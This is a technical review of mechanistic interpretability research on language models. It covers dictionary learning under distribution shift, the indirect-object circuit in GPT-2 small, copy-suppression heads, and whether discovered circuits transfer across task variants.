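But the account is less neat than he had hoped. The researchers found many approximate rules that feed into one another, much like those Nikankin and colleagues found, and almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers. They could not explain how the model detects that a reference list requires addition. They say there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 when the feature is active, but the examples don't establish how often. Because they used a different model and different units, their results can't show that superposition caused the problem in Olah's original investigation.

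The narrow inputs corrected a mistake the researchers had made using general text. They had first thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in the examples they saw. Running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 showed exactly which pairs activated the feature. They still needed varied text to discover that it was also active outside arithmetic.

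### Learned features on unfamiliar text

Features learned from broad data still depend on the text used to train them, even though they aren't tied to a template. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that their transcoder could match the model perfectly on its training text while computing a different function, and could then fail on other inputs. In one example where it did badly, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The transcoder could reconstruct almost none of the model's activity on the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

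According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same autoencoder twice on the same model and dataset may produce different concepts, so the training text doesn't fully determine the features.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, with one direction for each feature. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the best possible dictionary for a dataset must satisfy. One is that no feature may be active only when some other feature is also active. Real sparse autoencoders met the conditions on their training dataset but increasingly failed them on more distant datasets. A dictionary that fails the conditions is not the best one for the new text, though its features may still be useful.

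Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation. A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and these change with the text. If the dictionary's main directions no longer match them, it misses part of the activation. They measure the mismatch as

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F,$$

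where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects an activation onto the main directions for the new text, $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ projects it onto those of the dictionary, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. They prove upper and lower bounds on the avoidable loss, both proportional to $\Delta^2$.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the activations on new text have an average squared size of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, for a total of 10. The best single direction captures 9 and loses 1. If the dictionary's direction is off by 30 degrees, it captures $9\cos^2 30^\circ + \sin^2 30^\circ = 7$ and loses 3, so the avoidable loss is 2. Here $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2 30^\circ = 0.5$, and both bounds also equal 2.

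In a small network, Lim and colleagues changed the inputs gradually and found that the mismatch and the reconstruction error rose together. For language models, they compared the original dictionaries with ones refitted to the new text. The table shows how much the model's loss changed when they replaced the activations at one layer with a transcoder's reconstruction, where zero would be perfect.

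| New text | GPT-2 small, original | GPT-2 small, refitted | Pythia-1.4B, original | Pythia-1.4B, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages newer than the model | 0.0281 | 0.0167 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
| Prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.0473 | 0.0014 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |

Refitting removed almost all of the error in two of the GPT-2 cases and much less in Pythia. For an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, the error on the hallucination prompts fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Both columns for each model are scores on new text, so they show how much of the error a better dictionary could remove, not how much worse the original did on new text than on familiar text. The errors are also small in absolute terms. A change of 0.0473 in loss corresponds to a change of about 5% in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

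A small error can still change the explanation. For one prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", Lim and colleagues measured how much three features favoured nationalities over unrelated words. With the original dictionary the total was −0.55, so the features seemed to work against the model's answer. With the refitted dictionary it was +1.39, although the features' activations were the same.

The geometric explanation is probably incomplete. When the researchers only rotated GPT-2's dictionary to match the hallucination prompts, the mismatch fell from 7.63 to 0, but a score for how much the top 32 features affect the output worsened from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only when they also refitted the individual directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) likewise traced the failures of sparse autoencoders on new combinations of features to the dictionary, in experiments where the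 true features were known. A better method of choosing the active features did not meaningfully help with the same dictionary.

Refitting takes less than three seconds for GPT-2 small or Pythia-1.4B, but it changes what the features stand for, so a researcher has to check the features' descriptions again. Refitting also requires about 2,000 activations from the new text, which researchers can easily collect from financial filings but not from the unforeseen inputs that Olah was most worried about.

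## The circuit for naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small

Several groups have tested one circuit on new inputs, each in a different way. The task is the one with Mary and John. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which attention heads produce this answer. (Shlegeris was one of the authors.)

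The prompts came from 15 templates, most of them very similar to the example, filled in with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Each template had two versions, one naming the answer first and the other naming the giver first. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

A model can complete these prompts correctly by listing the names, removing any name that occurs more than once, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that the circuit carries out these steps.

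### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the word after it, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
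| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads both write information about the position of the first. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and read this information. Their output changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Induction heads normally help to predict the next token of a repeated pattern, but in this circuit later heads use their output as a pointer to a position.

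Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They replaced what one head sends along one route with what it sends when the prompt contains three unrelated names, then measured how far the logit difference fell. They also separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. The logit difference was roughly

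$$2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position matters more than twice as much. If only the position signal is reversed, the formula gives −1.32, so the model should answer "John". The measured value was −0.99.

The negative name movers were harder to explain because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident so that its penalty is smaller when it makes a mistake.

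### How well the circuit matched the model on its own templates

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps the template's grammar but not the information that one name occurs twice. They left the MLP layers intact in this test, although the task depends on them. Ablating every MLP layer after the first made the model prefer the wrong name.

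The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the model's. Wang and colleagues didn't think this was enough, because a model may have two mechanisms for the same job and a circuit with only one of them could still score well. They therefore added a completeness test. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

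should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model stay similar when both lose the same heads. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers built sets step by step to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. Those sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

The minimality test measured how much removing each head changed the score after a suitable set of other heads had already been removed. Removing any one of the heads this way changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

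The 87% does not show that the full circuit is complete. A much simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no negative or backup name movers, scored within 0.1 of the model, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would choose the simpler circuit, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete. Miller and colleagues also found that the full circuit's faithfulness is highly sensitive to the details of the ablation. One such detail is whether heads or the connections between them are ablated. Wang and colleagues described a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads at particular positions.

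Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put similar requirements into the form of statistical tests. The circuit failed all three of the strict ones:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each beat the other on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
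- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added. About 20% of the circuit's connections could go with little effect on faithfulness.

Two circuits that a compiler had written into small models passed all three tests, so the standard can be met, but it is strict. A circuit that reaches 87% of the model's average score will probably score below the model on most prompts, and would then fail the equivalence test even if it described the main mechanism correctly. On a looser test, the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Wang and colleagues had clearly found something, but their circuit was incomplete and included unnecessary connections, even on the task they built it for.

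### The worst prompts from the same task

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They used resampling ablation, replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from a replacement prompt with three unrelated names. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacements, for a million pairs.

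They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's:

$$D = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ and $q_t$ is the circuit's. It is zero if the two agree completely. A divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives the tokens the model expects about 150 times less probability than the model does, on a (geometric) average. Unlike the logit difference, this measure covers the whole vocabulary and not just the two names.

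In the main experiment, the replacement could have a different place and object from the original prompt. In a milder version, only the names differed.

| KL divergence | Any place and object | Same place and object |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 1.65 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 8.83 |

The worst pair in the main experiment consisted of two ordinary prompts. In the original prompt, Tiffany and Sean went to the house, and Sean gave a basketball to someone. In the replacement prompt, Samuel and Adam went to the garden, and Daniel gave a drink to someone. The model predicted "Tiffany" for the original prompt, but the circuit's top prediction was "them", which is a natural way to finish the replacement prompt. "Them" was also the circuit's top prediction in seven of the other nine worst pairs. Components outside the circuit therefore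 seem to carry information about who is present and what kind of word should come next. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept most such information constant, and their score compared only the two names, so this result doesn't contradict their 87%, but it does show how much of the prediction the score left out.

The milder version is a fairer test of their claims, and there the typical divergence was low. The maximum was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst pairs that the paper lists, the circuit repeated the giver's name. In one, Jacob gave a necklace to "Jacob", while the model correctly predicted "Stephen". Avoiding the repeated name is the one thing this circuit is supposed to do. (In three of the ten, the replacement prompt happened to contain the giver's name too, which may have interfered.)

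The circuit did especially badly on prompts with romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. That may be right, but four of the ten worst pairs in the main experiment involved a basketball. All ten had a woman's name as the answer and only men's names in the replacement, so missing information about gender could be part of the explanation. Ten extreme cases aren't enough to settle this, and the dataset had only eight objects.

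uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many prompts such a search needs. With 1,736 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is, with 99% probability, an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. No such guarantee is available for the maximum.

### Prompts that repeat both names

The three-step rule depends on exactly one name occurring twice. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to confuse the model by making both names occur twice, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the object. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the longer text alone didn't cause the increase.

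The explanation correctly predicted a weakness on inputs that were not used to build it. But the model still preferred the right name on 77% of the prompts, even though simply following the rule would have left it with no name to output.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts and on a version in which Mary occurs three times. If the rule means that the model suppresses the most frequent name, the model should answer "John" in this version. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

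| Prompt | Model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse on the new prompts, while the circuit did almost as well as before. The circuit therefore no longer described the model, although its accuracy alone could be mistaken for evidence that it generalises very well.

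Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the duplicate-token heads, which loses nothing on the original prompts because no other name repeats. On the new prompts, the second "Mary" would also reach those heads, but its route lies outside the circuit, so the ablation replaces its signal with an average. The circuit therefore always receives the signal that "John" is the repeated name. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the circuit.

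The original prompts could hardly have exposed this problem, because GPT-2 small almost always answers them correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model made 640 errors on 60,000 prompts of this kind, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on about 99% of them, however the circuit worked internally.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. Both circuits contain all 26 of the original heads and no others. To the original 110 connections, the researchers added 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, which let the extra names reach the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. These circuits recovered 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. They score lower than the original circuit on the same prompts because their S-inhibition heads also suppress "Mary" to some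 extent, as they do in the full model.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Some S-inhibition heads, such as 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. Previous-token head 2.2 favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the answer.

The three-step rule failed on these prompts, even though the list of heads still applied. Nainani and colleagues followed the original method, so their result covers only attention heads. An extra sentence about Mary is also a small change, and Rai and colleagues later compared circuits across a wider range of variants. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that reuse can happen, but that researchers should presume neither reuse nor failure in a new setting.

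### The same heads on other tasks

Wang and colleagues themselves found some evidence that the heads aren't specific to sentences about giving. They ran GPT-2 small on a repeated sequence of random tokens, the usual test for induction heads. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Head 0.10 didn't stand out on this test. In ordinary text, it attends to earlier copies mainly when the current token is a name, and a test on random tokens would miss this.

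Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuit with one for a quite different task. In that task, the model is given a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does this poorly, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium and first confirmed that it has a similar circuit for indirect objects.

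Each circuit consisted of the most important 2% of heads for its task. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and this determines what the mover heads copy. The model uses the repetition differently in each task. Inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, while in the colours task three other heads point the movers towards the object in the question. The known circuit in GPT-2 small for predicting a later year than the one given shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names, so a large overlap between tasks can't be assumed.

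The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help the model choose. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, or to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

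The experiment shows that the mover heads respond to inhibition in the same way when the options are colours. "Steers the movers away from an option" therefore describes these inhibition heads better than a description that mentions names or subjects. The experiment doesn't show that the model could have reached 93.7% by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to run the experiment.

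The negative head's role carried over less well to the colour task. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, the head attended to the repeated name and lowered that name's logit, which helped the model answer correctly. On the colour task, it attended mostly to the first token of the prompt and had little effect.

Researchers can also use more varied sentences from the start when looking for an explanation of the name task. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) searched the activations of six models for a small set of directions that controls which name the model chooses. It used 165 sentence frames to find these directions, then tested them on 27 new frames with 40 new names and on the 15 original templates. Reversing the activations along these directions reversed the choice of name in all six models. This result locates the information that controls the choice but does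 not identify which heads put it there.

### What a negative name mover does in ordinary text

The largest change to the original account concerns head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. It concluded that the head's main role is to lower the logits of tokens, not only names, that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the text. The head does this by attending to the earlier occurrence. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

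This explains the head's behaviour on the templates. The head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it already appears in the prompt.

McDougall and colleagues supported the account with evidence from the model's weights as well as from text. They computed one table for what the head attends to and another for how it affects the output, as Elhage and colleagues had done for one-layer models. This method is less exact for a head in a late layer, because the head's inputs have passed through many other components, and the researchers had to assume a simplified form for them. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token made the head attend most strongly to that token. For 84.7%, attending to the token put it among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most.

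They then measured how much of the head's effect this explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, in two steps:

1. They kept what the head takes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position, and replaced the rest with an average.
2. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token the head is attending to.

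They compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect on the output with its average. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}},$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions over OpenWebText. The result was 76.9%. If removing the head causes a divergence of 0.100, for example, keeping only copy suppression brings it down to 0.023.

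This is strong evidence about a main role of head 10.7, since it covers the kind of text the model was trained on and not just one template. But the percentage depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect by the net change in loss, but only 45% by the average absolute change in loss. Part of the 76.9% also probably reflects a lenient test, because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on the KL measure, although head 10.7 scored highest.

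The first step is lenient because it keeps the head's real attention to the selected tokens without explaining how the head computes it. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the predicted tokens, the share explained fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they included related words (such as "prison" for "prisons") and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They also say they can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. The result is mixed for the dispute between Olah and Shlegeris, because the researchers could use the weights to give a good general description of the head but still needed data to account for most of its actual behaviour.

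On the prompts Wang and colleagues used, head 10.7 attends to names and lowers their logits, as they reported. They also noticed that it lowers the logit of the correct next token in repeated random text, and suggested that it has a role beyond their task. Copying the remaining name is nearly always right on their templates, so a head that suppresses copying looks harmful there. In ordinary text, where copying is often a mistake, the head lowers the model's loss on average.

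It is less clear why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that these heads may restrain an overconfident model, which is close to the original idea of hedging, or correct naive copying by earlier layers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) fits the second idea. In a 160-million-parameter model, harmful copying of names appeared by training step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only by step 6,000. The order alone doesn't prove that one caused the other. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) counts somewhat against the first idea, since a copy-suppressing head in a small sorting model made the model slightly more confident.

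When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They attributed this to the backup heads, and guessed that training with randomly disabled parts had made the model robust. Copy suppression also explains part of the result. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads have little to suppress, so they lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation by later components. The backup heads use a different mechanism, which is still only partly understood.

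## Copying and entity binding, where circuits differ between inputs

Adding one sentence about Mary stopped the circuit for names from matching GPT-2 small, even though the model kept using the same attention heads. When a circuit fails on a new version of a task, the model may be using a different mechanism there, or the circuit may have described only part of a single mechanism. Two studies from 2026 compared circuits across many versions of a task and seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail on other versions, and took this as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked quite different but did the same computation.

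### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues used four tasks: naming the indirect object, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks and compared only variants that differ in one respect, such as the number of people or the word order. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, using a gradient-based method called EAP-IG and keeping the top 5% of connections, and then scored it on 200 test prompts from each comparable variant. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

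A circuit's score varies a little with the choice of test prompts, so the researchers needed a threshold for failure. For each variant, they drew two random samples (with replacement) from its test prompts and scored the variant's own circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two scores that only 5% of repetitions exceeded. Its median was 5.6 points, where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1. Let $C_i$ be the circuit found on variant $i$ and $D_j$ the test prompts of variant $j$. Transfer from $i$ to $j$ fails if

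$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j).$$

Both circuits face the same prompts, so a circuit doesn't fail merely because every circuit scores poorly on that variant.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
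| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The failures in the one-way column vary widely in size. Some entity-binding circuits lost most of their score, while no addition circuit fell short by more than about 3 points on any variant, whether the problem was "10 + 50 =" or a question in words. Two of the addition pairs count as one-way only because the noise floors for addition are so low.

The largest drop that Rai and colleagues discuss comes from prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one of them. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

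| Position of the object asked about | Circuit for position 1 | Circuit for position 8 | Position's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On prompts about the last object, the circuit for that position scores 0.93 and the circuit for the first position scores 0.27. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but its detailed results give 0.80.) Most of the first-position circuit's drop comes between positions 7 and 8, so its score doesn't fall steadily with distance. A researcher who tested it only on the first seven positions would have thought it held up fairly well.

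The circuit for position 8 transfers to position 1 under this criterion, but it scores 1.22 there, which means it favours the right answer more than the full model does. In the same model, the circuit for eight objects scores 1.98 on prompts with two objects, and this also counts as a successful transfer. Only a score that is too low fails this criterion, so the counts may understate how often a circuit fails to match the model on another variant.

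The noise floor also includes only the variation from the choice of test prompts. Discovering the circuit again on new prompts would add more variation, so some of the smaller failures may not be repeatable.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them compare ordinary names with "Person X" and "Person Y", one pair in each model. This change may be more than superficial, because the letter prompts end in "Person", which has already occurred several times with a letter after it. That gives induction heads a pattern to continue that the ordinary prompts lack. Three other pairs involve the last position in entity binding, and one compares two harder versions of the name task. Even in these seven pairs, one direction did better than the other, falling short by only 6 to 18 points. The circuits still had a good deal in common, and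 each worked to some extent on the other variant.

### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

A high score doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in Llama on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
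| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit, the entity binding circuit and the mixed circuit are all the same size. The mixed circuit does as well on addition as the addition circuit and better on entity binding than the entity binding circuit, although neither single-task circuit is useful for the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is roughly two circuits combined, but a researcher could not tell this from its scores.

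An uneven mixture can work. When the researchers mixed the name task with repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit dedicated to the name task, with only 30% of the prompts coming from that task.

This doesn't always happen. With a cruder discovery method, the circuit for the half-and-half dataset scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The cruder method reproduced the effect in seven of the nine task pairs the researchers tried. They say that circuit discovery allows mixing and that faithfulness doesn't reveal it.

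Adding more kinds of prompt to a narrow dataset can produce a circuit that works on more inputs, but that circuit may combine different mechanisms. If so, a researcher who tries to interpret it as one algorithm will get a confused explanation.

### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups and running ordinary circuit discovery on each group separately. They use the standard estimates of how much each connection matters, but initially keep them separate for each prompt instead of averaging them over the dataset. For each prompt, they take the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total estimated effect and compress it into 20 numbers. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.

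The method separated tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of name prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from one task's groups scored near zero on almost all of the other task's prompts.

The method worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, it mostly put the two variants into different groups. The resulting circuits divided clearly between the variants in four cases, but random groups also showed a division in two cases. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to specify the number of groups within a task, which someone exploring a new dataset would not know. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

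### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues made a much smaller change to the inputs. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. Only the frequency of the words in the training text varies between conditions. There are four frequency bands, with word lengths matched across them, and a control condition that samples words according to their frequency. The researchers found three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75.

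They used ACDC, a method that goes through the connections one by one and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.

The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger, and in all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the variation came from repeating circuit discovery with new words from the same band.

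The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. In every model but the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Connections found in only one band also improved accuracy on the other bands, which suggests that their function was largely not specific to that band. In the largest model, adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band.

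They also ran interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the last word with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked equally well. This evidence is weaker than it seems and less convincing than the transfer results. The researchers report the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. The stream already holds the answer by then, so the swap shows that models store answers in the same form for rare and common words, but it shows little about how they compute them.

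Suppose a model has two routes, A and B, that do the same job, and the discovery method removes any connection whose loss changes the output by less than 0.010. On common words, removing A changes the output by 0.009, so the method removes A and keeps B, the only route left. On rare words, removing A changes the output by 0.011, so the method keeps A and can then remove B. The two circuits share no connections, but either works on both kinds of word. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

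### Could the tests have found a real difference?

A failure to find separate mechanisms is informative only if the tests can detect them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt opens with one token, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what came after it. If it opens with the other, the model has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying and spared the memorised rule, while ablating the MLPs did the reverse. This showed that the six models used different parts for the two rules.

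They ran the same discovery and transfer tests on the six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections found for only one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can clearly detect a difference this large, but a rule that uses attention and one that uses MLPs are about as different as two mechanisms can be.

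The researchers note that they could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also note that their circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the study can't rule out specialisation by token position or by features inside a component. They did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for connections tested on their own band. It vanished when they used zero ablation instead of resampling, and they attribute it to resampling. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left little to measure. Word frequency does affect the layer at which the models' answers settle, which is later when the words are rare.

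A smaller version of the experiment, on subject–verb agreement, gave similar results. The circuits differed in structure but generally worked on other bands too. They did significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models, by 1.9 points.

### Keeping connections or keeping components

The same circuit can score very differently depending on which connections the ablation leaves intact. A strict ablation keeps only the connections in the circuit. Many studies use a more lenient one, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit. For the connections shared by all five conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the largest model's accuracy was about 12% with the strict method and about 97% with the lenient one. In the smallest model, the two methods differed by 22 percentage points.

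These figures are for a deliberately stripped-down set of connections, so a whole circuit would usually gain less. But under the lenient method, almost any circuit that includes the right components looks nearly perfect, so it is hard to tell whether two circuits do different things. A successful transfer test is therefore more informative if the researchers kept only the chosen connections.

### Why the two findings are compatible

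The studies varied their inputs in different ways. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, so a model could plausibly use one mechanism for both. Adding a third person to the sentence, or asking about the last of eight boxes, may require additional steps, so it would not be surprising if the model used partly different mechanisms for those inputs. Rai and colleagues also cite separate work on entity binding that found three interacting mechanisms where an earlier study had described a single circuit.

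The studies also agree that structural similarity is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, so overlap could not distinguish the first two groups. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so circuits can be expected to differ in structure even when the task is unchanged.

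A circuit's failure to transfer to other inputs is stronger evidence because it concerns what the circuit does, but it still doesn't prove that there is a second mechanism. For example, the circuit for names failed when "Mary" occurred two or three times, and adding connections to the same heads repaired it.

One-way transfer is particularly hard to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. This would probably count as a one-way failure by Rai and colleagues' criterion. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits, plus others. That explanation doesn't directly apply to the 86 one-way pairs, where all circuits in a model had the same number of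 connections. Transfer could still be one-way in those pairs if a circuit found on easy prompts leaves out supporting connections that matter only on hard ones.

To show that a failed transfer reflects two mechanisms, researchers would need the kind of evidence available for the two-rule models: one group of components whose removal impairs performance on the first variant but not the second, and another group whose removal does the opposite.

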